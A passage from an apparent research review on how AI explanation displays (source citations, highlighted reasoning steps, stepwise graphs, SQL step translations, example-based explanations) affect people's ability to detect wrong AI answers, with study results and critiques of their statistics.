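Contradictions helped in the larger experiment too, where three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones (*p* = 0.002). With only three inconsistent explanations, however, people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. Because most people still accepted the answer despite the contradiction, Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

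When participants saw an explanation without links, they rated the justification almost the same for correct and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. When they saw only links, they rated it 4.45 for correct answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

### Highlights that link an answer to the question

Evidence can also come from the question itself, for instance when a person asks about a text they have supplied. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought for such cases. A chain of thought is the series of steps a language model writes as it works towards an answer. In the highlighted version, the model first repeats the question and marks the facts it treats as important. It then marks the same facts where they appear in its steps, and the interface shows each fact in the same colour in both places. A reader can trace each number or name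 in the answer back to the question without searching for it.

The researchers tested this on arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages. They selected 120 highlighted answers, 60 correct and 60 wrong, and made a plain copy of each by removing the highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had at most two minutes for each. The last row of the table and the values of *d′* are calculated from the results.

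| Measure | Plain steps | Highlighted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Error detection | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| False rejection | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| *d′* | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy, 10% wrong | 78% | 82% |

Highlights cut the time students took by almost 25%, but students accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their accuracy would be higher with highlights whenever fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. On this basis, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by about three percentage points on average across 17 sets of questions. That gain would come from people accepting more answers, since *d′* fell. When 10% of answers are wrong, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be more accurate than the students with highlights.

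The loss is also better supported than the gain. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test, but the spread in the students' scores suggests that the 17-point loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 6-point gain on correct answers could be.

The scoring may exaggerate both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as rejected. Students who saw plain steps were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would raise their rejection rates for both wrong and correct answers, even though they had not found an error. Reporting the time-outs separately would show how much of each difference remains.

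Highlights can mislead because they show where a number came from, but not whether the model left something out or calculated correctly. In one of the mistakes, the passage described an American football player who kicked three field goals in the fourth quarter, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model didn't highlight the 37-yard kick and answered "two". A student who compared only the highlighted facts would have found that they matched. In another problem, the model highlighted the right facts but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

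### Signs that evidence is failing

An interface can easily record how often people open citations. A low rate is a warning sign. If people check where they need to, the rate should also be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but it was almost the same in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A designer can test this by adding some answers known to be wrong and recording whether people open the source, how long they spend on it, and whether they then reject the answer. If trust rises when links appear but few people open them, the links are raising trust even though most people aren't using them to check the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest drawing attention to sources by highlighting them or placing them above the explanation.

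Click counts don't measure whether the sources support the answer. González and colleagues found that 60% to 65% of people's mistakes involved a plausible passage that did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the model named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth name and religious order, which had nothing to do with adoption. Another 30% to 35% of mistakes were like the National League example, where the passage shared words with the question but supported a different answer.

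Citations that don't support the answer seem to be common in commercial products. Liu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that popular AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that search engines and language models often produce misleading citations. They draw on two 2025 publications, a comparison by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of how eight AI search engines cite news and an assessment by Wu and colleagues of how well language models cite medical references. Results are likely to vary between models and subjects, so a designer should sample answers from the intended system and check whether each cited source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether those words support the statement.

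High citation accuracy does not guarantee that people will catch errors. A citation counts as accurate if the linked page supports the answer, so a wrong answer can pass the check by linking to a page with the same mistake, which also makes the answer more convincing. A link to a page that contradicts the answer fails the check, even though a person who opens the page can discover the mistake. A developer who raises citation accuracy by dropping every source that disagrees with the answer would remove the evidence people need to reject it. The check should therefore cover correct and wrong answers separately and record whether the display for each wrong answer contains anything that contradicts it.

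One-sided selection is harder to notice because every quotation may be real and relevant. It can happen when a program chooses an answer and then searches for support, much as a search within the predicted class finds only examples with the predicted label. To detect it, a designer can take some wrong answers, search again using only the question, and check whether the results include a passage that contradicts the answer but was left out of the display. Between 20% and 45% of the participants who gave González and colleagues useful suggestions about explanations asked for more than one source.

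Si and colleagues tried to give people a more balanced view by having GPT-3.5 argue both for and against each claim. When GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, people who saw both arguments judged the claim correctly 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only the single explanation. When the single explanation was right, showing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. At these rates, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the single explanations are wrong.

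The arguments were also not real evidence, because GPT-3.5 could invent facts for the side it had to defend. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, the supporting argument gave his rank as third, while the opposing argument correctly gave it as fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader without the Wikipedia passage could not tell which was right. Quoting a passage for each side would solve this problem if software copied the words from the source and left a side empty when it found nothing to support it.

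## Displaying reasoning in steps that people can inspect

People can't look up the answer to a new arithmetic problem, so to check a model's answer, they have to solve the problem themselves or follow the model's reasoning. Language models usually write this reasoning as prose, which can persuade people without making the answer easier to check. In the experiment on tutoring decisions in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning increased over-reliance (*p* = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (*p* = 0.48).

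A stepwise display splits the reasoning into short steps and shows the result of each, so that a person can check each step separately. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues built three such displays for school arithmetic. Students who used them judged more solutions correctly than students who read plain text, and were better at identifying which step was wrong.

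### Turning a solution into a display

One of the problems describes a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long, and asks for its area in square feet. The bathroom measures 5 by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Zhou and colleagues produced the displays in three stages:

1. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tags the parts of the problem and its solution. Separate tags mark the facts in the question, the steps in words, the formulas, the calculations, the variables and the final answer.
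2. A template for each kind of display fixes the layout, the colours and the buttons.
3. A language model combines the tagged solution with the template and outputs a web page.

The tags keep the content the same in every display. Without them, a model that redraws a solution as a graph might reword a step or correct a mistake. For the experiment, an extra tag marked the step that contained an inserted error.

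Suppose a solution to the bathroom problem goes wrong in step 4:

1. Width in inches: 10 × 6 = 60
2. Width in feet: 60 ÷ 12 = 5
3. Length in inches: 20 × 6 = 120
4. Length in feet: 120 ÷ 10 = 12
5. Area: 5 × 12 = 60 square feet

In plain text, the error is in a sentence such as "The length is 120 inches, and dividing by 10 gives 12 feet." Readers can easily miss it because the final answer is plausible and both 10 and 12 appear elsewhere in the solution with other meanings. Rechecking only the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error, because the division is right.

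A graph puts the same numbers in boxes and joins them with arrows that stand for operations. One branch leads from "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to "60 inches", then "5 feet". A parallel branch leads from "20 tiles" and "6 inches" to "120 inches", then "12 feet". The two conversions lie side by side, one marked "÷ 12" and the other "÷ 10", so a reader can see that they should match. The graph would help less if the model had divided by 10 both times, because the branches would agree and only someone who remembered that a foot has 12 inches would notice the mistake.

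The three displays present the steps differently:

- Interactive chain of thought (iCoT) keeps the sentences but separates them into highlighted steps.
- Interactive program of thought (iPoT) turns each step into a line of pseudo-code, such as "length_ft = length_in / 10", beside a panel that shows the current value of every variable.
- Interactive graph (iGraph) draws the graph from left to right, with some explanatory text below it.

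iCoT, iPoT and iGraph all keep the question and a summary of its numbers in view on the left, and give each variable the same colour wherever it appears. They also have buttons for moving forwards and backwards. Only iCoT and iGraph reveal one step at a time.

### The experiment with students

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates at two American universities to plain text or one of the three displays, and analysed results from 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of inserted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students who marked a solution as incorrect also had to say which step was wrong.

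| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

According to Zhou and colleagues, each display was significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, though the result for iCoT was only just significant (*p* = 0.047 for judging solutions). The displays did not differ significantly from one another in how accurately students judged the solutions. No two groups differed significantly in the time they spent on each solution, so students who saw the displays did not do better merely by taking longer.

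The first column of results is hard to interpret because a student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Still, if the averages cover all ten solutions, students must have detected errors at a higher rate with iGraph than with plain text. The rate would be between 84% and 95% with iGraph and between 71% and 82% with plain text, depending on how students judged the one correct solution. The possible ranges for iCoT and iPoT overlap with the range for plain text.

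The results do not show whether the displays make people reject more correct solutions. Each student judged only one correct solution, so each group supplied about 31 such judgments. If a fifth of these were false rejections, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

Locating the faulty step is better evidence, because a student cannot do it just by being suspicious. Someone who rejected every solution and picked a step at random would find the faulty step only 14% to 25% of the time. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether their percentages refer to all the wrong solutions or only those that students rejected. On either reading, the share of wrong solutions in which students located the error was at least 17 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text. Some of this gap may come from students who saw the mistake in the text but miscounted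 the steps, since the displays separate the steps more clearly.

The printed statistics contain mistakes. The same test result (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) appears for judging solutions, for locating the step and for time, although three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value. The result is least believable for time, where the averages differ by at most seven seconds and the standard deviations are about 40. One comparison for locating the step also has an impossible value (*U* = 300.8), because *U* can only be a whole number or end in .5. The averages may still be right, but the significance levels need checking.

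It is also unclear how well the displays would expose a model's own errors. An inserted error spoils one step of a sound solution, but a model that misunderstands a problem may reason consistently from the wrong starting point. For example, it might take "6-inch tile" to mean a tile of 6 square inches, multiply 200 tiles by 6 and convert the result to about 8.3 square feet. Each step follows from the one before, so the graph would look consistent.

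Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends to all nine types of error, since students with the displays tended to do better on most of them. But the difference was not significant for any single type, and each student saw only one example of each.

The study also had no group that saw only the final answer or solved the problems alone. Students spent about a minute checking each solution, and undergraduates might solve a problem meant for schoolchildren just as quickly. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting a solution but does not show that checking one takes less effort than solving the problem.

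### Explaining database queries step by step

Stepwise displays may be more useful when people cannot read the model's output. Many companies keep data in databases that users search with SQL, a specialised query language. A language model can translate an ordinary question into SQL, but someone who doesn't know SQL sees only the result and cannot tell whether the query matches the question.

*SQLucid* (2024) describes a tool that translates the SQL query back into numbered steps in English. It uses fixed rules to produce the steps from the SQL, so they describe what the query does, whereas a model's explanation of its own work might not. In one scenario, a user asks which airport has the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January", which covers only one month of the quarter, and no step mentions the year.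 The user can rewrite the faulty step in plain English, and the tool corrects the query. Pointing at a name in a step highlights the matching data, and clicking on a step shows its intermediate table.

Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid and two other tools, DIY and MISP. They had ten minutes and eight tasks with each tool. DIY lets users replace wrongly matched words from drop-down menus, and MISP has them answer multiple-choice questions about the query. With all three tools, the first query was correct about half the time. Of the queries that people considered finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports almost the same results from 24 people who compared an earlier tool, STEPS, with DIY and MISP (86% for STEPS, 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP).

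A person's finished query may still be wrong because they relied too much on the model and missed the error, or because they noticed the error but could not fix it. The figures do not separate these cases, and the tools differ in how people repair errors as well as in how they find them. SQLucid and STEPS let users rewrite any step, while DIY's menus make some corrections impossible.

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 participants tried to repair queries that language models had got wrong. They repaired 55% when they edited the SQL directly, 56% with DIY's step-by-step explanations and menus, 60% with a graph of the query and 53% with MISP. These rates did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.82). Participants found the step-by-step explanations more useful for finding errors than for fixing them, but because every query was wrong, the experiment did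 not test whether people can tell wrong queries from correct ones.

The comparison may also underestimate the tools. When participants ignored a tool, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experts used DIY's features in 53% of the tasks that offered them, and one expert said that most errors were obvious at first glance. If people ignored the tools mainly when errors were easy, those tasks raised the score for direct editing.

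Steps in English can also look right when the query is wrong. The SQLucid paper's first author used the tool on 100 tasks and solved 89. One failure was a query for people whose citizenship was "French", when the database recorded it as "France". The intermediate table would reveal such a mistake if it came out empty, and a participant in the repair experiment noticed an error this way.

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduced Plan-of-SQLs, a method for answering questions about a single table. A language model plans the answer as a series of small steps, each with at most one condition, such as "Select rows where opponents = 0". The model translates each step into SQL, which a database program runs. The display shows the table at every step, with the selected rows and columns in yellow and the cells that meet the condition in green.

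Thirty-two computer science students used these displays or those from three other methods to predict the system's answer. They were right 93% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 84% to 87% with the others. Only language models judged whether the answers were correct. Three OpenAI models were right 72% to 77% of the time with the Plan-of-SQLs display, usually more often than with the other methods. Since the system answered 78% to 83% of such questions correctly, a judge that accepted every answer would probably have done better.

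*SQLucid* proposes the same design for other computer code, which can also be divided into statements that software can describe in English. The paper predicts that the design will work less well for code that relies on concepts that are hard to explain in ordinary words, such as linear algebra.

### Letting people question the model or do part of the work

A fixed set of steps may not answer a person's question, but a conversation could. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the date. They deliberately trained it on too little data, which gave it visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

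All 42 participants saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could also ask a chatbot about the graphs, and the other half could read a fixed list of questions and answers. All participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made predictions without help and answered eight multiple-choice questions about where the model was least accurate, for instance at which wind speeds.

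The chatbot group got 34% of these questions right and the other group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.55). Kruschel and colleagues expect little change with a larger sample, but their figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 13. Participants made only modest use of the help, and Kruschel and colleagues call the results preliminary.

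Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. No group worked without the graphs or without help, so feedback and common sense may explain this improvement. The multiple-choice questions also tested whether participants knew where the model is unreliable in general, not whether they could recognize a particular wrong prediction.

People can also question a language model before choosing an answer themselves. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 342 crowd workers multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and chemistry. On half of the questions, the workers could consult one of four language models as often as they liked. They were right 69% of the time with the best model and 48% to 54% of the time with the others.

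As people gained experience, they increasingly used the models to check particular options. For a question about how many people wanted President Nixon removed from office, someone might ask whether the figure was 79%. Such a check is not independent verification, because the confirmation comes from the same model that may be wrong. The experiment could not measure how often people caught errors, because participants had no fixed prediction to accept or reject. In a separate test with crosswords, people clearly preferred one model's help, yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles.

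*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) comes closer to measuring error detection. Participants predicted whether a system that answers questions about pictures would be right. Those who saw explanations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but the gain was statistically significant only when the system was wrong (*p* < 0.0001, versus *p* = 0.061 when it was right). The analysis pools several kinds of explanation, so it does not show that interaction produced the gain.

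People can also work out some of the steps themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of helping people answer 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points (not significant) where it was wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, this imbalance did not appear. This approach keeps a wrong AI answer from influencing people, but they have to do some of the work that the AI was meant to save them.

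### Smaller steps, traceable values or control over pace

Step size alone probably does not explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, because the plain text contained the same steps. Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Plan-of-SQLs also suggest that other features matter. When they allowed larger steps, the accuracy of a language model judging the answers fell by only 0.1 percentage points. It fell by 8.8 points when they removed the plan in ordinary language, and by 12.6 points when a language model, rather than a database program, transformed the tables. These changes may also have altered the system's answers, and a language model may not respond to a display as a person would.

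People who cannot read SQL may get most of the benefit from seeing the steps in plain English. In a small follow-up to the SQLucid experiment, eight people tried versions of the tool with some features removed. With only the editable English steps, 81.6% of their finished queries were correct, compared with 84.3% when they could also see the linked data and the intermediate tables. This difference is small compared with the variation between people. The extra features mainly seem to have saved time, since people finished on average 6.4 of the eight tasks with them and 4.9 without.

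When people can already read the steps, as in school arithmetic, the gain more likely comes from being able to trace values. All three of Zhou and colleagues' displays let students follow a number from the question through each calculation. Highlighted Chain of Thought also links numbers to the question, using colours, but students caught fewer errors with it, so that link alone is not enough. Students may have done better with the newer displays because these also make the operations and intermediate results easy to find, which lets students check how the model calculated a value as well as where it came from.

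Control over pace has the least evidence of helping people catch errors. Students using iPoT, which does not hide the later steps, did about as well as students using iCoT, which does. The chatbot for the bicycle model and the interface that let people choose image patches gave users even more control, but neither measurably helped them find errors.

No experiment has yet tested these features one at a time with enough people. A designer could start from plain text and add the summary, the colours, the intermediate values and the buttons separately. The test should use the model's own errors and mostly correct solutions, and participants should have to locate the faulty step.

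## What the successful designs share

Most designs that have helped people catch errors give them some information about the task, such as what a Caspian tern looks like or where Einstein was born, in a form they can compare with the prediction. A feature attribution gives people information about the model, but they also need information about the task to judge whether the prediction is right.

### What each design lets people compare

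A comparison can confirm a correct prediction or refute a wrong one, but few designs reliably help people do both. People also need some knowledge to make the comparison.

| Design | What the person compares | Can this settle whether the prediction is right? | Knowledge needed | Evidence against a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Highlighted features with the person's own view of what matters | No | How to do the task | Rarely |
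| Highlighted path through a maze | The path with the walls | A legal path proves the exit right | The rules of mazes | Yes, where the path crosses a wall |
| Nearest examples from the predicted class | The input with examples that have the predicted label | No, but a clear mismatch can refute the label | Which differences separate the classes | Only a mismatch |
| Nearest examples from several classes | The input with examples of the predicted label and its rivals | Sometimes, if the correct class is among them | Which differences separate the classes | Yes, if the correct class is among them |
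| Correspondence explanation | Patches of the input with patches of the examples | No, but a clear mismatch can refute the label | Which parts of the object matter | Only a mismatch |
| Selective explanation | The relevant highlights with the prediction | No | How to do the task | Sometimes, if relevant words favour another label |
| Evidence | The answer with a passage from a source | Yes, for a factual question and a trusted source | Enough to see whether the passage answers the question | Only if the passage contradicts the answer |
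| Reasoning in steps | Each step with the question and the earlier steps | Yes, if the person can check every step | Arithmetic, or what the query should do | Yes, at the faulty step |

### Testing verifiability as the common property

Fok and Weld argue that useful explanations let people verify the answer. Highlighted paths and quoted answers to factual questions fit this thesis. So does step-by-step arithmetic, although Zhou and colleagues did not show that checking a solution takes less effort than solving the problem.

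Labelled examples only partly let people check a prediction. A clear mismatch can refute a label, as when a bee-eater labelled as a lorikeet lacked a lorikeet's colours, but a match cannot confirm it, because another species might match even better. A drawn path, by contrast, can prove an exit right but not wrong. Refutation is enough for catching errors, so labelled examples and correspondence explanations can raise the error-detection rate without making correct answers any easier to verify.

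Selective explanations fit the thesis least well. Muting some highlights adds no information about a film review, and readers still have to judge the whole text. Yet muting helped people catch errors in Lai and colleagues' experiment with random reviews. This need not contradict the thesis, because muting may only have removed highlights that misleadingly supported wrong labels.

Such borderline cases matter because verifiability and success match perfectly in Fok and Weld's table of experiments, and that match depends partly on which studies they included and how they coded them. The only entry for nearest neighbours is the study of birds and everyday objects that introduced CHM-Corr, and they coded its explanations as not enabling verification. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same study as evidence that explanations can reveal a model's errors and lead to complementary performance.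 They cite *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) for the same point, but they leave it out of the table. If they had included it as a success, they would have had to either count two similar examples as verification or accept an exception.

A numerical measure could replace the coders' judgement. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the written justifications of language models. Raters judge whether each answer is correct, first without the justification and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the first judgement was right. They calculate the share of second judgements that were right in each group, and the score is the average of the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5,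 however accurate the model is.

In a test with competition mathematics, 19 undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Zhu and colleagues then used language models as raters to test ways to improve the justifications. Adding information from a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or from an external fact-check helped, but rewriting the justifications in a different style did not. If people respond as the language models did, a design has to give them information that the model's original argument lacks.

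However, this score cannot explain why people catch errors, because it measures whether they catch them. To test the thesis without circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking separately, before they know how well each design works.

### Intuitions about the task and about the model

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in how people reason. They asked 26 people to think aloud while judging AI predictions, and identified three ways in which people came to overrule the AI:

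- They had a strong intuition about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They had an intuition about the features, and found something in the explanation that discredited the prediction.
- They saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

Half of the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age, occupation and working hours. The others read short biographies and chose which of five professions each person had. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a LIME attribution for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two nearest training examples, with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them. The AI was wrong on six of the 16.

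The table gives the share of right decisions. The figures for correct and wrong predictions are calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

| Task and cases | Working alone | With LIME | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Profession, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
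| Profession, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Profession, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

With LIME, people abandoned many right answers when the AI was wrong. With examples, they did about as well on these cases as they had alone, and they still benefited from the AI when it was right. Because the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases, people with examples achieved complementary performance on both tasks. At the AI's ordinary accuracy, they would have roughly matched it, scoring 81% on income, the same as the AI alone, and 76% on professions, where the AI alone scores 75%.

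The think-aloud records suggest why attributions did worse. Some participants skimmed the coloured words instead of reading the biography, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". In ten cases, participants had chosen the right profession on their own but switched to the AI's wrong one after seeing LIME's highlights. In four of these, they accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the highlights, for instance because the words seemed meaningless. Examples left the biography unmarked, so people could form their own view first. People also learned new clues from the examples. One participant rejected "teacher" because the biography, like both examples of professors, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues.

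Most of the advantage seems to have come from a simpler sign, which was that the AI had also been wrong about both examples. This was true in 23 of the 78 decisions about wrong predictions with examples, and people made the right decision in 20 of the 23. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), hardly more often than with LIME (21%), although they had been right on 23 of the 55 when working alone. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its prediction was correct, so the sign produced no false alarms. A program could detect this sign as easily as a person could, and flag the prediction without showing the examples.

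Another experiment, by Wang and Yin, found no advantage for examples over attributions. According to Chen and colleagues, it used only examples that the model had classified correctly. This may explain the result, because participants saw no misclassified examples that could have warned them that a prediction might be wrong.

The sign requires no knowledge of salaries or professions, unlike the other two ways of overruling the AI. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but five people are too few to establish an improvement. Chen and colleagues call all of their statistical results exploratory. Their study also had no condition that showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so LIME may have done no more harm than the prediction alone.

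Participants could not tell which explanation had helped them. Eleven preferred the attributions, and seven of those eleven had done better with the examples.

### Contrast between candidate answers

People may catch more errors when they can compare the prediction with the alternatives. This effect is hard to separate from that of verifiability, because identifying the most likely species or the nearest of three maze exits already involves comparing alternatives.

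The clearest evidence for contrast is PCNN, which shows examples from several probable species, although contrast may explain only part of its gain.

Seeing contrasting explanations did not improve people's judgement when the model wrote both sides. The figures from Si and colleagues give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.75 whether people saw GPT-3.5's single explanation or its arguments for and against each claim. Those arguments could contain invented facts, unlike a labelled picture of a rival species.

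Ford and Keane's typical digits also helped people without showing any rival class. Contrasting possible answers can evidently help, but not all the successful designs do it.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs may work because people think about the case before the AI's answer influences them, which is the aim of cognitive forcing. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the right one.

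Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

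Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it barely changed their overall accuracy across all meals. The gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the meals alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so people with forcing were probably about five points less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference.

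The experiment also shows that people may ignore a check they could make. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could have noticed that one was missing. Nearly half of those without the AI identified that ingredient, but hardly anyone did when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. So a check must be easy, and people need a reason to make it. Fok and Weld expect forcing to work better with explanations that are easy to verify, because those take less effort to use.

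Having people judge a case before they see the AI's prediction isn't enough if the display gives them nothing useful to check. Chen and colleagues' participants had already judged every case alone, and they had to explain their reasoning aloud. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in only 13 of 31 cases with LIME, compared with 24 of 38 with examples. Judging first isn't always necessary either. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in hard mazes even though people saw them together with the AI's suggestion.

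A designer can also present evidence for and against several options without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that makes recommendations with AI that helps people test hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before they confirmed a suspect. Google DeepMind's assistant also shows evidence without giving a verdict.

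### More rejection without better judgement

A display can appear to help people catch errors merely because it makes them reject more predictions. The formula that Berger and colleagues use for people who receive AI advice shows how large this effect can be. Let *p* be the person's accuracy alone, *q* the AI's accuracy and *a* the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad and the two make independent errors, then

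accuracy = *p* × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *a*.

A display that makes people warier of an AI can change their accuracy without changing how well they tell good advice from bad. If the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, cutting the share of cases in which the person follows the AI (*a*) from 80% to 40% raises accuracy from 74% to 82%. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, the same cut lowers accuracy from 86% to 78%.

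This account explains the result for CHM-Corr's boxes, which left sensitivity unchanged, and much of the gain with PCNN. It may also explain some results with other aids. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Adding retrieved passages to the document made them rely less on the AI, and adding a language model's explanation made them rely more, but neither lowered their accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which three interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

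Rejecting more predictions overall cannot explain every gain. People given a spoken sentence of evidence, links to sources or filtered highlights caught more errors and also rejected fewer correct answers. In Chen and colleagues' income task, people shown examples rejected 38% of wrong predictions and 9% of correct ones, while people shown LIME explanations rejected 18% and 14%. These displays helped people tell wrong predictions from correct ones, at least compared with the alternatives the researchers tested.

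### When an explanation must describe the model accurately

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can use the explanation to check the answer. But Li and Yin's invented feature scores show that an unfaithful explanation can also steer people towards discriminatory decisions.

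Baer and colleagues varied the accuracy of highlights on a curve to measure how faithfulness affects understanding. Participants predicted which of two classes the AI would choose, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
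| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even perfect highlights showed only where to look. Participants still had to work out that a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B, and many never did.

These results do not show whether faithful highlights help people catch errors, because the simulated AI was always right. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately. For example, when the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow, faithful highlights would mark the snow, which might make people doubt the label. Unfaithful highlights on the ears would look more sensible, and people might accept the label more readily.

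Some checks depend on an accurate account of what the system did. Someone who approves a database query by reading its steps in English needs those steps to describe the query the computer will run. The warning sign in Chen and colleagues' study works only if the display shows the AI's real predictions for the examples. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can and cannot do.

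An audit examines the model's actual reasons. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, and a separate program justifies the decision by pointing out that the applicant's debts exceed their income. A loan officer could check the debts and correctly refuse the loan, but an auditor who saw only that justification would miss the use of the postcode. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions for this reason, and suggest that explanations of the model's reasoning may be more useful for audits, debugging and legal compliance. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that people given such explanations may still overestimate how well they understand the model. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted its decisions little better than chance.

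### An experiment to separate the accounts

Studies usually change several things at once. PCNN, for example, adds rival species along with their names and pictures. A better experiment would show one group a basic display, such as a bird picture with the predicted species, the model's confidence and the nearest example of that species. Each other group would see the same birds with one change to that display.

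| Change to the display | Account that it tests | Result that would support the account |
|---|---|---|
| A box on the feature that distinguishes the species, or a box of the same size elsewhere | Verifiability | *d′* rises only with the box on the right feature |
| An example of the runner-up species, or only its name | Contrast | *d′* rises more with the picture than with the name |
| The label appears only after people have given their own answer | Thinking first | *d′* rises although people see no new information |
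| The model's own prediction for the example | Signs of unreliability | *d′* rises even among people who know little about birds |
| A general warning that the model makes mistakes | Readiness to reject | People reject more labels and *d′* stays the same, as it does with the other changes |

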